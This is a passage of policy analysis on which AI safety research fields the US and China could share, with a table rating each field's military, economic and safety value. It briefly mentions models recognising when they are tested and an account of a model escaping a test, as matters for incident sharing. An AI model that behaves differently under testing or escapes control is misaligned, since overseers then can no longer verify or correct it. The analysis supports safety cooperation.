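Research within a single field can vary widely in how easily it converts into military or economic power. "Evaluation" covers both a test for biased answers, which could hardly strengthen an army, and a technique for drawing out a model's full hacking ability. A government should therefore ask the four questions about the particular method or document it might share, and use a comparison of whole fields only as a starting point.

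Sharing some methods can also make them less useful. If developers train their models on text that contains a published test, the models' scores on it rise without any real change in the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes reliable testing before release harder. Two governments might do better to share how they design tests than to share the exact questions.

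Interpretability is hard to rank because its practical value is still uncertain. Some developers use it to supplement their alignment tests, but according to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* it is unclear whether it works better than simpler techniques. For now, it may therefore do little to prevent accidents or to get a weapon approved.

Stop functions range from trivial to very difficult. An off switch for a program on one computer is easy to add. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* points out that shutting down a system spread across many machines is harder, and that a system with a critical task, such as driving a car, has to hand the task over before it stops. Recalling a drone while its signal is being jammed is harder still.

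The United States might learn as much from China about incident reporting as it teaches. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that American officials could learn from that experience. A full account of how a model escaped from a test also describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but the two countries can leave out such details and still warn each other.

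Unpublished defences against an enemy's tricks convert most readily into military power, as do recall functions that withstand jamming. New test methods can matter as much if a weapon is waiting for approval. Alignment training has great economic value, but China already has the basic techniques. Incident reporting and the verification of agreements convert least. In the table, an asterisk marks an entry that rests mainly on judgement or on an invented example.

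| Kind of research | Does it prevent shared accidents? | Does it raise performance? | Is fielding waiting for it? | What does sharing add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Some, by finding faults before a system enters service* | No, because a test does not change the system | Often for autonomous weapons, since US rules require realistic testing | A moderate amount, because B still has to run its own trials* |
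| Adversarial robustness | Some, mainly by preventing false alarms* | Yes in war, because fewer of A's countermeasures work* | Partly, since the US Army wants proof that ground vehicles can resist attack | Little for published tools, but much for an unpublished defence* |
| Alignment training | Yes, if it stops systems from acting without orders* | Yes, as human-feedback training showed | Perhaps for planning systems that commanders do not trust* | Little for basic methods, which Chinese developers already use |
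| Interpretability | Uncertain, because its practical value is unproven | Slightly, through a few more efficient designs | Probably not, because simpler tests may do as well* | Little, where the research is already public* |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes, if they keep weapons knowledge from terrorists who threaten both states* | Usually not, but techniques for drawing out abilities can | Yes for some commercial models, whose developers tie release to the results | A good deal, since Chinese laboratories had been slow to adopt them |
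| Verification of agreements | Indirectly, by making limits on dangerous systems credible* | Hardly, because it mostly confirms claims already made* | No, because neither side needs it to approve a weapon* | Much, because both sides have to trust the same equipment* |
| Incident reporting | Yes, because a warning can keep A from mistaking a malfunction for an attack* | Very little, unless a report explains how to fix a fault* | No, because a report comes after the system is in use* | Much, because often only the side that had the incident knows the details* |
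| Recall and stop functions | Yes, because a commander can call off a mistaken attack* | Yes for weapons, because commanders can launch in more doubtful cases* | Possibly, since a draft US bill would require them in autonomous weapons | Little for a simple off switch, but much for recall under jamming* |
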